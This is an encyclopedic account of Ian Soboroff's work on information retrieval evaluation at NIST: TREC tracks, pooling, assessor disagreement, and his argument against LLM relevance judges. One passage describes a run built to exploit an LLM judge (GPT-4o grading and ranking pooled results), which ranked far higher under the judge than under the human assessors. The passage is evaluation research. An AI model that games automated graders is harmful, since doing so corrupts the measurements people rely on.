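# Ian Soboroff: from information retrieval research to TREC and generative AI evaluation at NIST

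## Doctoral work at UMBC and the move to NIST

Ian Soboroff is a computer scientist who works on information retrieval, the study of how computer systems find documents that answer a person's question. He leads the Retrieval Group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, and chairs the program committee of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Most of his research is on evaluation, which involves working out whether one search system is better than another and how much to trust the result.

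TREC is an annual exercise that began in 1992. NIST gives out a set of documents and a set of search problems. Universities, companies and other laboratories run their own systems on them and send back the results. NIST scores all the results against the same answer key, and the groups meet in November to discuss them. Each task within TREC is called a track and has its own data and organizers. Researchers who never took part can use the data afterwards to test new search methods.

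### How a test collection works

A track produces a test collection made up of documents, topics, and relevance judgments that record which documents answer which topics. The design comes from the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, in which Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing 1,400 aeronautics abstracts by testing each one on 225 short questions.

A TREC topic is more detailed than what people type into a search box. *Test Collections*, Soboroff's lecture for a course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), uses topic 351 as an example. Its title is "Falkland petroleum exploration", its description is a question about what information exists on petroleum exploration in the South Atlantic near the Falkland Islands, and its narrative excludes documents about exploration in continental South America. That exclusion settles many cases that two readers might otherwise decide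 differently.

For each topic, a participating system returns up to 1,000 documents, ranked best first. Its output for all the topics is called a run. Cleverdon's collection was small enough to assume that every document had been judged for every question, but nobody can read half a million news stories for each of fifty topics, so NIST uses pooling. In the classic TREC task, it merges the top 100 documents from each run for a topic into a pool and removes duplicates. An assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, then reads the remaining documents and marks each one relevant if it contains anything that would go into a report on the subject. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant.

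Judging relevance still takes a lot of work. According to Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, a typical track takes six contractors two to four weeks. *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections* (2012) reports that the eighth TREC, in 1999, needed 86,830 judgments for 50 topics, an average of more than 1,700 documents per topic.

Pooling misses relevant documents, which TREC's organizers have never denied. The misses matter for comparing systems only if they favor some systems over others. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, summarizes a 1998 check by Justin Zobel, who found that the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems and that the collections were not biased against systems that had not contributed to the pools.

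For this task, TREC usually uses the judgments to score a run by its average precision. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, and a system puts one at rank 1, another at rank 3, and never finds the third. Precision at rank 1 is 1, because the only document so far is relevant. At rank 3 it is 0.67, because two of the three documents are relevant. The missed document contributes 0, so the average is 0.56. The mean of these scores over all topics, called mean average precision, determines the system's place in the table.

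To find out whether a change in the answer key matters, one ranks the systems under each key and compares the two rankings. The standard tool is Kendall's tau. Take four systems that rank A, B, C, D under one key and A, C, B, D under the other. Four systems make six pairs. Five of the pairs come in the same order both times, and only B and C change places. With *C* for the number of pairs that agree, *D* for the number that disagree and *N* for the number of systems,

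τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2) = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs in the same order, (1 + τ)/2, is often easier to interpret. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) note in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* that researchers often treat two rankings as effectively equivalent when tau is at least 0.9, which means at least 95 percent of pairs are in the same order.

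### Training at UMBC

Soboroff earned all three of his degrees at UMBC. His curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in computer science in May 1995, a master's in January 1998 and a doctorate completed in September 2000. As a student, he worked in NIST's Manufacturing Systems Division in the summers of 1994 and 1995, where he wrote software tools for ISO 10303, a standard for exchanging data about products and how to make them.

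Soboroff spent his first year of graduate research on virtual reality, including stereo viewing for a tool that showed radiologists CT scans in three dimensions. He turned to information retrieval in June 1997, when Charles Nicholas became his adviser. His publications over the next few years covered visualizing text collections, recognizing authors by their writing style, and software agents, which are programs that exchange messages in a shared language to complete a task. The agent work contributed to CARROT-2, a distributed retrieval system he designed to store and search hundreds of gigabytes of text, a large amount at the time.

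The dissertation, *Combining Content-Based and Collaborative Filtering*, dealt with a different problem. In filtering, unlike search, the user's interest stays fixed while new documents keep arriving, and the system decides which ones to pass on. A content-based filter compares the words of a new document with the words of documents the user liked before. A collaborative filter ignores the words and recommends what people with similar tastes liked. The content-based filter tends to return more of the same, and the collaborative filter can't recommend a new document that nobody has rated.

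Soboroff combined content-based and collaborative filtering using latent semantic indexing, a technique that starts with a large table with a row for every word and a column for every document. A matrix factorization (the singular value decomposition) rewrites the table as a set of underlying dimensions, and the method keeps only the strongest. Words that tend to occur in the same documents end up close together, so a document about "oil" can match a request for "petroleum". In a 1999 workshop paper, *Combining Content and Collaboration in Text Filtering*, Soboroff and Nicholas replaced the document columns with user profiles, each built from the words of documents relevant to that user. The dimensions therefore captured patterns across users, and a new document could match a person through words from the profile of someone else with overlapping interests. The document needed no ratings because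 the method matched it by its text.

He tested the idea on the Cranfield abstracts in a May 1998 technical report. That September he went to the Xerox Research Centre Europe in Grenoble for six months, where he built content-based and hybrid filters to support an existing collaborative system for workgroups. Back at UMBC, he led the university's entry in the TREC-8 filtering track. Voorhees and Harman, in *The Eighth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-8)*, count sixty-six groups participating in the conference.

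TREC was poorly suited to testing a collaborative method. A test collection has no community of users, so topics have to stand in for people, and the method can gain only where the topics overlap. But good test topics should vary, as Soboroff stresses in his own lecture. *Related, but not Relevant*, the journal article on the TREC-8 work, came out in 2002.

### Ranking systems without judgments

The paper that made Soboroff's name in evaluation grew out of his reading of a study by Ellen Voorhees, a NIST researcher. A long-standing complaint against test collections was that people disagree about relevance, so an answer key records one person's opinion. Voorhees (1998) measured how much this matters. For 48 topics from TREC-4, she had three sets of judgments, one by the original assessor and two by other assessors. Choosing one of the three for each topic yields 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys,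 all equally defensible. She scored the TREC-4 runs with different answer keys and compared the resulting rankings.

The assessors disagreed a lot, but this hardly affected the order of the systems. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide from a presentation of the results, gives a mean tau of 0.938 between rankings, so about 97 percent of pairs of systems kept their order. Similar results held for other sets of queries, other measures and other types of assessor. Absolute scores changed with the assessor, so the finding supports comparisons between systems but not the use of scores on their own.

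The finding has held up fairly well. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise on a TREC collection from 2019, with very short topics, four grades of relevance and neural search systems. For Voorhees's work, they list a somewhat lower correlation, 0.890, and an overlap between assessors of 0.36, meaning that two assessors agreed on about a third of the documents that either called relevant. In their own data the overlap was only 0.15, yet the correlation (tau) was 0.897. Although the overall ranking was stable, closed-source language models and systems trained to imitate them changed places a great deal under the new judgments and often dropped.

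Voorhees's paper surprised Soboroff. If the judgments could change this much without disturbing the ranking, he wondered how close to random they could get. Soboroff, Nicholas and Patrick Cahan tested the extreme case in *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments* (2001), which removed the assessors altogether. They built the pool for each topic in the usual way, drew documents from it at random, treated those documents as relevant, and scored every run against them. They called these random selections pseudo-relevance judgments.

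*Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments* (Sakai and Lin, 2010) describes the 2001 team's method in more detail. The team drew fifty samples, using data from five TRECs (the third and the fifth to eighth). They used the mean and standard deviation of the true number of relevant documents to decide how many documents to draw, so the method still relied partly on human judgment. The number drawn mattered much less than which documents were drawn. The team also found that the predicted ranking improved if they left duplicates in the pool, so that a document returned by ten runs went in ten times.

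The rankings correlated positively with the official ones, at various pool depths and with various ways of sampling. For a coin-tossing assessor that is remarkable, but it falls a long way short of what Voorhees had found with human assessors. Aslam and Savell, in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems in the Absence of Relevance*, a short paper of 2003, give figures for one version of the method:

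| TREC | Tau with the official ranking | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 76% |
| 6 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.39 | 70% |
| 8 | 0.48 | 74% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right. Worse, although the method placed most systems sensibly, it made the best ones look like the worst. Soboroff and his co-authors reported this in their abstract. It is a serious failure, because the main purpose of an evaluation is to find the best systems.

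Tau is poor at exposing this kind of failure because a wrongly ordered pair at the bottom of the table lowers it as much as one at the top. Yilmaz and colleagues give an example using another low-effort method, which pools only the top document from each TREC-8 run. The overall tau with the official ranking looks respectable at 0.733, and tau among the ten worst systems is 0.955. Among the ten best it is −0.378, which means that more pairs are in the wrong order than in the right one.

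Aslam and Savell suspected that the random-judgment method was measuring popularity, which would explain both why it worked and why it failed where it did. To test this, they defined the similarity of two systems as the number of documents both had returned, divided by the number that at least one had returned. If two systems return 100 documents each and share 50, their similarity is 50/150, or one third. They then ranked the systems by average similarity to all the others, which requires no judgments, random or real.

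This ranking matched the official results about as well as the 2001 method did, with taus from 0.40 to 0.58. It matched the 2001 method much more closely, with taus from 0.75 to 0.86, and the two agreed strongly on the best systems, which both misranked. Soboroff, who supplied the data for the comparison, has accepted the explanation and now calls the 2001 results "a popularity contest".

The mechanism is clearest in the version that kept duplicates, where a document's chance of being drawn was proportional to the number of systems that retrieved it. Soboroff reports that in TREC-8, an average of 11 systems retrieved a given relevant document, against 3 for a nonrelevant one. A typical relevant document was therefore between three and four times as likely to be drawn as a typical nonrelevant one, which produced the positive correlation. But an excellent system earns its lead by finding relevant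 documents that the others miss, and those were rarely drawn. The method could not distinguish such a system from a terrible one, which also returns documents that no other system does, but because it retrieves badly.

Popularity is still a useful rough signal. Sakai and Lin compared several later methods of this type and found that counting how many runs had returned each document did as well as any of them. They wanted to forecast results for participants in NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, who in one 2006 task waited four months after submitting runs to see how they had done. In 2001, Soboroff and his co-authors were thinking of web search engines, whose documents change too often for ordinary judging. They said their method would not be useful at TREC, where NIST had already committed to paying for human judgments. Soboroff later concluded more broadly that using one system's output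 as the answer key measures only how much other systems resemble it, and in 2024 he used this argument against relevance judgments by language models.

After his doctorate, Soboroff stayed at UMBC as a visiting research assistant professor. In June 2001, according to his homepage, he joined the Retrieval Group at NIST, while still teaching an occasional course at the university. That September, he and his co-authors published their work on doing without the assessors NIST employs.

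## Running TREC tracks and checking their test collections

When Soboroff joined the Retrieval Group in 2001, it already had two leading figures in search evaluation, Donna Harman and Ellen Voorhees. Harman had started TREC, and Voorhees had led it since 1996. Voorhees's study of disagreement among assessors had prompted Soboroff's own 2001 paper. He organized tracks with Harman and wrote several of his studies of test collections with Voorhees.

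### What a track organizer does

A track organizer defines the task, finds the documents, arranges for people to write and judge the topics, chooses how to score the runs, and writes up the results. Soboroff's first track was Filtering, which he ran in 2001 and 2002 with Stephen Robertson of Microsoft Research.

The 2002 track used about 800,000 Reuters news stories covering one year. In its adaptive task, a system started with a topic and three relevant stories, then processed the rest in date order. It had to accept or reject each story immediately, and received judgments only for the stories it accepted. Assessors could not judge stories during every system's run, so NIST had to prepare the judgments in advance.

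The organizers also had to decide how heavily to penalize a wrong acceptance. Under one of the two measures in *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report* (Robertson and Soboroff, 2002), a system gained 2 points for each relevant story it accepted and lost 1 for each nonrelevant one. If a story has probability *p* of being relevant, accepting it brings 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so a system should accept only when *p* is above one third. A system that accepted nothing would score zero, which is harder to beat than it sounds. Most of the adaptive systems scored above zero in 2002, and the organizers called this a welcome result.

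For fifty of the topics, NIST assessors judged stories that several search systems had found, and those judgments guided the next round of searching. Each topic took two to seven rounds, and together they produced more than 21,000 judgments. After the participants had sent in their runs, the assessors judged another 42,000 documents to look for relevant ones they had missed. The median topic gained 8.5 relevant documents, but seven topics gained more than fifty each. Four of those seven had passed to a new assessor for the second round. Robertson and Soboroff thought they probably should have discarded the topics that kept yielding more relevant documents. Even so, the first 21,000 judgments alone ranked the systems in nearly the official order, with correlations between 0.912 and 0.996 depending on the task and measure.

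For the other fifty topics, the organizers tried to do without assessors. Reuters editors had already labeled every story with subject categories, so the organizers used pairs of categories as topics and counted a story as relevant if it had both labels. If this had worked, TREC could have had many more topics for very little money. But systems did so much worse on these topics than on the assessors' topics that the organizers judged the category topics not useful. One explanation, untested at the time, was that Reuters required only one category per story. Editors added a second when it stood out or when they were unsure which was right. A story that belonged in both categories could therefore easily have just one label and be wrongly counted as not relevant.

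The following table also includes the later tracks. The years and names come from the overviews and related papers listed in *Ian Soboroff*, his page in the dblp computer science bibliography.

| Track | Years | Task | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 2001–2002 | Pick relevant stories from a stream | Stephen Robertson |
| Novelty | 2003–2004 | Find sentences that are relevant and new | Donna Harman (2003) |
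| Terabyte | 2004–2006 | Search a very large web collection | Charles Clarke, Nick Craswell, Falk Scholer, Stefan Büttcher |
| Enterprise | 2005–2008 | Search an organization's pages and email | Nick Craswell, Arjen de Vries, Peter Bailey and others |
| Blog | 2006–2010 | Search blogs, including for opinions | Iadh Ounis, Craig Macdonald and others |
| Web | 2009–2011 | Search the general web | Charles Clarke, Nick Craswell and others |
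| Microblog | 2011–2012 | Search Twitter | Iadh Ounis, Craig Macdonald, Jimmy Lin |
| Entity stream filtering | 2012–2014 | Find documents that should update a profile | John Frank and others |
| Dynamic Domain | 2015–2017 | Support complex searches by professionals | Grace Hui Yang, John Frank, Zhiwen Tang |
| News | 2018, 2020 | Help people read the news | Shudong Huang, Donna Harman |
| Incident Streams | 2019–2021 | Label emergency-related social media posts | Richard McCreadie, Cody Buntain |
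| TREC-COVID | 2020 | Search coronavirus research | Kirk Roberts, Ellen Voorhees and others |
| Deep Learning | 2022–2023 | Search with plentiful training data | Nick Craswell, Bhaskar Mitra and others |

### Judging what is new

In most TREC tracks, a system gets full credit for ten documents that all report the same fact. The Novelty track, which Harman introduced in 2002, tested whether systems could find information the reader had not yet seen. Each system received a topic and an ordered set of documents, split into sentences, and had to return the relevant sentences that added something to what came earlier in the set. Whole documents would have been too coarse a unit, because almost every news story contains something new.

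The first year's answer key was a failure. To save money, NIST reused old topics, and most of the assessors had neither written them nor chosen the relevant documents. Soboroff and Harman (2005), in *Novelty Detection*, report that the assessors marked a median of only 2 percent of the sentences in relevant documents as relevant. They marked 93 percent of those as new, so systems had almost no repetition to detect. An instruction to avoid choosing consecutive sentences also confused the assessors. Soboroff and Harman advise other researchers not to use the data.

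For 2003, the assessors wrote fifty new topics, 28 on events and 22 on opinions about controversial subjects. For each topic, they found 25 relevant news stories and went through them in date order. A second assessor did the same independently. The organizers used the topic author's choices as the answer key and scored the second assessor as if that person were a competing system, to see how well a human could do.

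The score combines precision and recall. If the answer key has *A* sentences, the system returns *S*, and *M* are in both, then precision is *M*/*S*, recall is *M*/*A*, and

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*M* / (*S* + *A*).

The median share of relevant sentences rose to 38 percent, and 66 percent of those were new, so the data were now usable. But assessors still differed widely on some topics. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Novelty Track* (Soboroff and Harman, 2003) reports that, of the 1,220 sentences for topic N31, the topic's author marked 985 as relevant and the second assessor marked 74. Even if all 74 were among the 985, the second assessor's F would be 2 × 74 / (74 + 985) = 0.14.

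Over all topics, the second assessors had an average F score of 0.58 for relevant sentences and 0.46 for new ones. The best systems reached this level, which Soboroff and Harman took as roughly the best possible performance. The comparison makes the systems look better than they were, because so much of the text was relevant that a system could come close to the human score by returning every sentence. One run had a recall of 1 and an average precision of 0.41, which is what a system gets by returning everything. Those figures allow an average F of up to 0.58.

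The 2004 results support this reading. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Novelty Track* (Soboroff, 2004) describes the track's third and final year, when irrelevant documents were added to make the task harder. The assessors were now TREC veterans, and they were also more selective. They marked 19.2 percent of sentences as relevant and 8.4 percent as both relevant and new, while the systems returned 49.5 and 41 percent. The second assessors now did much better than the systems. One topic was about the arrest of Augusto Pinochet in London. Nearly every sentence in its documents contained words like "Pinochet", "Chile" or "dictator", and most systems returned nearly all the sentences, but only a few were about the arrest.

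Assessors agreed less about novelty than about relevance. In 2004, the second assessor chose a median of 60 percent of the sentences that the topic's author had marked relevant, but 35 percent of those the author had marked new. Judging novelty requires remembering everything read so far, and a disagreement about an early sentence affects which later sentences count as new.

### A collection built during a pandemic

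A normal track uses a fixed set of documents and runs for several months. That didn't suit the spring of 2020, when hundreds of papers on COVID-19 were coming out every day. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes how a group of nine, including Soboroff and Voorhees, ran TREC-COVID in five rounds a few weeks apart. Each round used a newer release of CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus papers and preprints that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners updated daily.

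| Round | Runs due (2020) | Articles | Topics | Teams | Runs | Judgments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 23 | 51,103 | 30 | 56 | 143 | 8,691 |
| 2 | May 13 | 59,851 | 35 | 51 | 136 | 20,728 |
| 3 | June 3 | 128,492 | 40 | 31 | 79 | 33,068 |
| 4 | July 6 | 157,817 | 45 | 27 | 72 | 46,203 |
| 5 | August 3 | 191,175 | 50 | 28 | 126 | 69,318 |

In all, 92 teams submitted 556 runs, though some teams may have entered under more than one name. The five topics added in each round reflected current events. For example, a topic on dexamethasone as a treatment was added in Round 5, just after the main trial of the drug was published in July.

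Judging required some knowledge of medicine or biology. Seventeen assessors were indexers at the National Library of Medicine, who normally assign subject headings to papers. Ten were medical students whose hospital rotations had stopped, and the Allen Institute paid for forty more people with medical or biomedical degrees. Roberts and colleagues do not consider this improvised staffing a reliable model for the future. They also say human judges are needed because, if a machine could determine whether a document was relevant, the search problem would already be solved.

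The organizers published the judgments after each round so that teams could use them to improve their systems. Because a system could then return documents already judged relevant, the organizers removed every previously judged document from a run before scoring it, a method known as residual collection evaluation. The drawback was that each run's score depended on the judgments from a single round.

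Access to earlier judgments helped a great deal. The best fully automatic run in Round 1 used no machine learning and no biomedical knowledge. In Round 5, the best fully automatic run that did not use the earlier judgments placed 33rd.

The documents also kept changing after people had judged them. Between the releases for Rounds 2 and 3, about 7,000 articles disappeared from the collection, including roughly 600 that had already been judged. About 2,000 of the 7,000 had only received new identifiers, as could happen when a journal published a preprint. The organizers had to match the old identifiers to the new ones, remove judgments for missing articles and have assessors recheck articles whose text had changed.

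The pools had to be shallow because there was so little time. In Round 1 the organizers took one run per team and guaranteed judgments for only its top seven documents per topic. Many topics were also very broad. Assessors found 77.3 percent of the judged articles at least partially relevant for a topic on how cytokine storms work, compared with 7.9 percent for one on hand sanitizer. The cytokine storm topic almost certainly has many more relevant articles that nobody judged. Roberts and colleagues report that a separate study of the collection's stability found that more judging would probably have raised the systems' scores but hardly changed their order. Roberts and colleagues would still use more topics, and narrower ones, another time.

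### The handover at TREC

An archived copy of NIST's *Retrieval Group Home page* from March 2013 lists Voorhees as group manager, so Soboroff took over the group after that. dblp credits him with the 2021 TREC overview and lists him as first editor of the proceedings from that year on. He and Voorhees continued to work together, and their best-known recent joint study revisited a collection that Voorhees and Harman had described two decades earlier.

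### How far to trust the collections

Soboroff has studied several ways in which a collection could mislead researchers who use it years after its track ended.

One of them is size. The collection for TREC-8's main search task has about 525,000 documents, and assessors judged about 0.3 percent of them for each topic. In a collection ten times as large, the same amount of work would cover 0.03 percent. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, including Soboroff and Voorhees, showed in 2006 that pools too small for their collection favor relevant documents containing the words of the topic's title. Voorhees explained why in slides for CLEF, a European series of search evaluations. Systems tend to rank documents with the title words first. In a small collection these soon run out, so a pool of the top 100 documents also includes other kinds of relevant material, but in a large collection the pool may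 contain little besides documents with the title words.

A story about drilling for oil near Port Stanley might be relevant to the topic on Falkland petroleum exploration without using any of the words in the topic's title. If no pooled run ranked that story highly, the answer key treats it as not relevant, and a later system that finds it gets no credit. In *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections*, the longer version of the study, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) found this bias in the AQUAINT news collection as TREC used it in 2005, and thought it likely in the much larger GOV2 web collection. The effect depended on the size of the collection, not on how many relevant documents a topic had.

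For the 2006 Terabyte track, NIST assessors therefore judged both an ordinary pool and a random sample that went deeper into the runs. In *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2007) found that the two sets ranked the systems somewhat differently. Gaps in the relevance judgments are much more worrying when they follow a pattern like this, because adding topics with the same gaps does not correct them.

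An answer key can also be wrong about the documents it covers. Voorhees had shown in 1998 that replacing one assessor with another hardly changed the ranking of systems, but her assessors were fairly similar. In *Relevance Assessment: Are Judges Exchangeable and Does It Matter* (2008), Peter Bailey, Nick Craswell, Soboroff and three others compared judges who differed more. Some were task experts who had written the topics, some were task experts who had not, and some were neither task experts nor topic authors. Agreement between the groups was low, and the resulting differences in system rankings were small but consistent. They concluded that judges with neither qualification may not be an adequate substitute for topic authors. This problem had been more extreme in the first Novelty track.

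Ben Carterette and Soboroff studied outright mistakes by assessors in *The Effect of Assessor Error on IR System Evaluation* (2010). Researchers had begun paying anonymous online workers for judgments and spreading fewer judgments over more topics, which left fewer judgments to offset a careless assessor's errors. The study simulated assessors who made systematic errors and found that average scores were fairly robust, but the rankings of systems could change a lot. Voorhees's reassuring result about honest differences of opinion therefore does not extend to every kind of bad judgment.

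By 2020, neural search models had become a new reason to doubt the old collections. These models represent queries and documents as numbers meant to capture their meaning, so they can match texts with few words in common. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated pooling with different mixes of systems and found that pools from traditional systems alone could bias the scores of neural ones.

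Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested the question in their title, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, on the TREC-8 collection from 1999. They ran three neural models and two systems based on BM25, a standard word-matching formula. They pooled the top 50 documents from each, along with 52 of the 1999 runs that had not contributed to the original pools. The new pool contained 3,842 documents that had never been judged. Assessors found only 158 of them relevant, about 4 percent, and none for 18 of the 50 topics.

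Adding these judgments barely changed the ranking of the runs. For all 134 runs, tau between the rankings under the old and expanded answer keys was 0.9933 by mean average precision, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. Tau was 0.9991 by precision in the top ten documents. No run found more than 23 of the new relevant documents, which is less than one for every two topics.

The neural systems in this test were fairly weak, though. All three were trained on a different dataset and not tuned for this one, and two of them ranked below plain BM25. Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge that better systems might have found more unknown relevant documents. But they argue that the old answer key would be unfair only to a system that ranked many such documents ahead of most of the known ones, on enough topics to matter. They consider that unlikely, and their argument is plausible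 for a collection with such deep pools.

A second experiment in the paper shows that system rankings can barely change even when the answer key is missing many relevant documents. Thirteen of the 1999 runs were manual, meaning that a person had helped with the search. These runs had contributed 1,131 relevant documents that no automatic run brought into the pools. Voorhees and colleagues removed all of these documents and tried to recover them with the neural runs and the leftover automatic runs. They recovered fewer than 100, so the answer key lost more than a fifth of its 4,728 relevant documents. The new ranking of systems still had a tau of 0.9818 with the original. The manual runs were good enough to stay ahead without the lost documents, and the automatic runs had mostly not found those documents anyway. But a new automatic system that found the lost documents would have received no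 credit for them, and researchers could not have detected this problem from the high tau.

Voorhees and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2020 study to the quality of the collections. The earlier work examined shallow pools, while TREC-8 was one of the most expensive TREC collections, with pools 100 documents deep. They extend their conclusion only to similar collections, such as those from TREC-6 and TREC-7. They concede that building deep pools from excellent runs is hard advice to follow today, when a collection of half a million documents is modest.

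## Should a language model write the answer key?

Few groups can afford pools as deep as those of TREC-8. By 2023 they had a cheap alternative to assessors, a large language model (LLM) that outputs a relevance grade when given a topic and a document. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues reported an early test in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), in which they had GPT-3.5 and the chatbot YouChat redo samples of TREC judgments. They set out arguments for and against LLM judges and a compromise, and they thanked Soboroff for his ideas.

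Soboroff gave his own answer in a July 2024 keynote at a workshop of SIGIR, a leading information retrieval conference. He turned the keynote into the article *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, which NIST's list of his publications dates to February 2025. A footnote says the views are his own and not necessarily NIST's.

### The argument against

Soboroff argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem. A search system predicts which documents are relevant, and so does an assessor, who predicts whether a document would go into a hypothetical report. An evaluation treats one set of predictions as true and measures the other against it. Anyone who thinks an LLM is a good judge of relevance should therefore, he argues, use it as the search system. Soboroff concedes that LLMs were too slow and costly for this in 2024, but he considers that an engineering problem.

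The next step is what he calls the ideal-ranking theorem. The usual measures score a ranking against the answer key, and they reach their maximum when the ranking puts every document the key lists ahead of every document it doesn't. No system can therefore score higher than the answer key itself, turned into a run. The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a maximum.

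Suppose ten documents are relevant to a topic, and an LLM's answer key lists eight of them plus two that are not relevant. Each system's score is the share of its top ten documents that appear in the key. A system that copies the key scores 1.0, while a perfect system, which returns the ten relevant documents, scores 0.8. With a correct key, the first system would score 0.8 and the perfect system 1.0.

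Soboroff expects this to happen in practice because developers build their search systems from the same LLMs that would write the key. A system that improves on its LLM finds relevant documents that the key lacks and loses points for them, so the next generation of models would look worse than the last. In a footnote he jokes that this might be a good thing, since developers would throw away every new model and nobody would have to worry about them.

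He does allow some uses. An LLM can write the key if it has more information about relevance than the systems it measures, for example because someone has trained it on human judgments for the same topics. In 2007, Soboroff, Stefan Büttcher, Charles Clarke and Peter Yeung did something similar when they trained a classifier on TREC's human judgments and used it to label documents that nobody had judged. He warns that the LLM's advantage may not last, because later systems may do better or may have been trained on the same judgments. An LLM could also check an assessor's judgments for mistakes, though it shouldn't just prompt the assessor with "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?", since people trust computers more than they should. LLM labels may also be good enough to use as noisy training data.

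### The case for LLM judges

The best evidence for LLM judges comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) collected labels of good, neutral or bad for search results from people who had just searched for their own purposes. These labels gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other. The team chose the LLM and prompt that agreed best with the searchers, and compared the LLM's labels with those of people other than the searchers.

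| Labeler | Accuracy, relative to typical crowd workers | Time needed | Relative throughput | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | Hours to days | 1/100 | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | Hours to days | 1/15 | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | – | Hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | Minutes to hours | 10 | 1/20 |

GPT-4 beat the employees at a 160th of the cost. Bing had been using LLMs for most of its offline measurements since late 2022.

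Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 judgments from a 2004 TREC track. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best of their 32 prompts reached 0.64, compared with the 0.52 they calculated between two groups of trained assessors on other TREC documents. But the worst prompt reached only 0.20, and paraphrases of the best one ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do well, so choosing a prompt still requires trustworthy human labels.

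A larger trial took place in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer using documents that a search system has found. The trial used UMBRELA, an open-source tool that Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) built to reproduce Bing's method. Soboroff and seven co-authors released the resulting study as a preprint in November 2024 and published it at the ICTIR conference in 2025.

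In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, they compared four ways of making the judgments for 77 runs from 19 teams:

- NIST assessors did everything, as in earlier years.
- UMBRELA did everything.
- UMBRELA filtered the passages, and assessors judged what was left.
- UMBRELA made a first judgment, and assessors revised it.

The UMBRELA ranking of the runs was close to the assessors' ranking, with a tau of 0.89, about what the earlier studies found when one set of human assessors replaced another. To the team's surprise, the two mixed methods came no closer to the all-human ranking than UMBRELA alone, so the extra human work seemed to bring no clear benefit. The assessors were generally stricter than UMBRELA.

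The abstract concludes that UMBRELA's judgments can replace fully manual ones for measuring how well runs perform, and that the work "validates the use of LLMs in academic TREC-style evaluations". Soboroff had told the SIGIR workshop the opposite a few months earlier. The abstract's conclusion is hard to reconcile with his advice, but the data are compatible with his argument, since the study compared systems that existed in 2024 and he worries mainly about systems that match or surpass the judge.

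### The reply from Clarke and Dietz

Clarke and Dietz, who had co-written the 2023 paper, objected within weeks in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They pointed out that the 2023 experiments had already produced a tau of 0.86, and that their team had still warned against dropping human assessors. They also thought the new figure overstated the agreement, because some of the 2024 systems were so weak that any judge would have put them at the bottom, which raises tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two keys put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite order. Researchers reuse test collections to show that a new method beats the best existing ones, and agreement was weakest in those comparisons.

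Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to fool an LLM judge. They pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and had it rank the best ones by comparing them in pairs. The run came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated everyone doing something similar by re-ranking every submitted run with UMBRELA's labels. This consistently improved the runs according to the human judgments, which supports Soboroff's point that a good judge is also a good search system. But UMBRELA was then useless for telling the improved runs apart.

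| Systems compared | Tau between UMBRELA and human rankings, as submitted | After re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-ranked systems, tau was −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as the judge, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judges.

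The figures for the top systems are less decisive than they look. Assessors had judged only 27 topics, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise. Tau also tends to fall when only closely matched systems are left, whoever does the judging. They don't report how well two groups of people would have agreed about the same 20 systems, so it's hard to say how much of the drop the LLM caused. The order of twelve systems with human scores within 0.04 of each other would be unreliable under any answer key. The inflated scores and the 23-place gap for the planted run are better evidence, since the team built that run to exploit a specific weakness and succeeded.

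### Whose mistakes the key shares

Soboroff acknowledges that a human answer key has a ceiling too, because assessors make mistakes and a system that got those answers right would lose points. The theorem holds for any key, so it can't show that people should write the key. It also doesn't show that a flawed key will rank two ordinary systems in the wrong order.

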